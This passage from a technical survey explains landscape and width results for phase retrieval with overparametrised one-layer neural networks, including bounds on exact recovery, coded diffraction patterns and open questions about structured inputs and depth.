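The right-hand sum is the loss of a student whose weights are all zero. At any local minimum, the loss is therefore at most two-thirds of that sum for a student with one neuron, one-sixth for ten neurons, and about 2 per cent for a hundred. This bound holds for every noiseless data set and every choice of measurement vectors.

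A low training loss does not by itself show that the student has recovered the signal, so McRae also compares the d × d matrix Σₖ θₖθₖᵀ with θ*θ*ᵀ. The student's matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any excess beyond the signal adds a nonnegative amount to every prediction, and these amounts cannot cancel. With a constant times d Gaussian measurements, a good fit therefore forces the two matrices to be close, even if the student is very wide.

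The proof of exact recovery repeats the argument with the student's remaining error in place of the signal. If the width p exceeds a constant multiple of the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, the error must be zero, and every neuron in the trained student is a multiple of the signal. At fixed α, rare large measurements make that eigenvalue grow like log d, so the required width does too.

For a 100 × 100 image, log d is about 9, so a student of that width has about 92,000 weights, while PhaseLift has 100 million unknowns. Constants in the theorem could change the comparison, but small experiments suggest that the width can be modest. With 50 unknowns and small sampling ratios, McRae trained students of one, two and three neurons on 100 random problems per setting. The three-neuron students recovered the signal every time, but narrower ones failed on some of the same problems.

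Later, McRae showed that the amplitude loss needs only a constant number of neurons with order d measurements, since large readings distort it less. The proof does not cover a single neuron with real data. In general matrix recovery, too much width can create bad minima far from the truth, as in an example by Richard Zhang that McRae cites. Phase retrieval avoids this because each measurement's matrix, like the signal's, has no negative eigenvalues.

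### Coded diffraction patterns

Coded diffraction patterns are closer to real optics than Gaussian measurements, but the d readings taken through the same mask are not independent. In *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026) proved what they believe is the first benign-landscape theorem for such data, covering complex signals and the intensity loss. If the student has order log⁵(2d) neurons, order log d masks are enough, so α is also of order log d.

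In one simple example, each of their masks blocks a random half of the pixels and multiplies the others by √2 with a random phase of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The proof had to deal with the dependence between measurements from the same mask. Cai, Jin and colleagues showed that no small set of measurements can account for too much of the total signal strength. They could therefore discard the largest measurements, even though the choice depends on the data, and keep enough information to control the error.

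The required width makes this theorem useful only for very large problems. For a 100 × 100 image, log⁵(2d) is about 95,000, nearly ten times the number of pixels, although a student with d neurons can already represent every matrix that PhaseLift searches over. If we ignore the unknown constant, the required width falls below d only when d exceeds about 500,000. The powers of the logarithm come from the proof, and nothing suggests that practical methods need so many neurons.

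### Inputs, noise, width and depth

Neural networks differ from the basic phase retrieval model in several ways, and the evidence is uneven across them.

The mechanism still works when the student and the target don't match. A GeLU neuron cannot represent a square, but it still finds the signal at the predicted α. Montanari and Wang's theorem also allows random noise in the labels, although their experiments have none. With noisy readings, the overparametrised landscape theorems guarantee an estimate with error proportional to the size of the noise, up to logarithmic factors for coded diffraction.

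There is less evidence about structured inputs. The landscape theorems of 2025 and 2026 cover random masks and measurement vectors with independent non-Gaussian entries. McRae also proved a version for Gaussian inputs whose variance differs between directions, as it does in natural images, where a few broad patterns account for most of the variation. With a penalty on large weights, the number of measurements needed depends on how many directions have substantial variance, and the total dimension can be infinite. These results concern the landscape with enough neurons and do not give the α at which gradient descent starts to work. Montanari and Wang list non-Gaussian inputs, and inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, as an open problem for their thresholds.

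This theory of width covers one neuron, or a very large number of neurons taken after the input dimension d has gone to infinity. With a few neurons, the Hessian blocks of different neurons interact, so the simplification the theory relies on fails. Practical networks are often at least as wide as their inputs, which neither case covers.

The largest gap is depth, since all the students in this section have only one trained layer of weights, and Montanari and Wang keep the output weights fixed. In a deeper network, the inputs to each later layer act as its measurement vectors. They are not Gaussian, and they change as the earlier layers train, so the proof that splits the data into a known part and a fresh part does not apply directly. Researchers could still look for the mechanism in a deeper network. When the loss plateaus, they can compute the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue and check whether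 it separates from the band, and whether training then leaves the plateau along its eigenvector. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues made this check for a single neuron with 2,048 weights.
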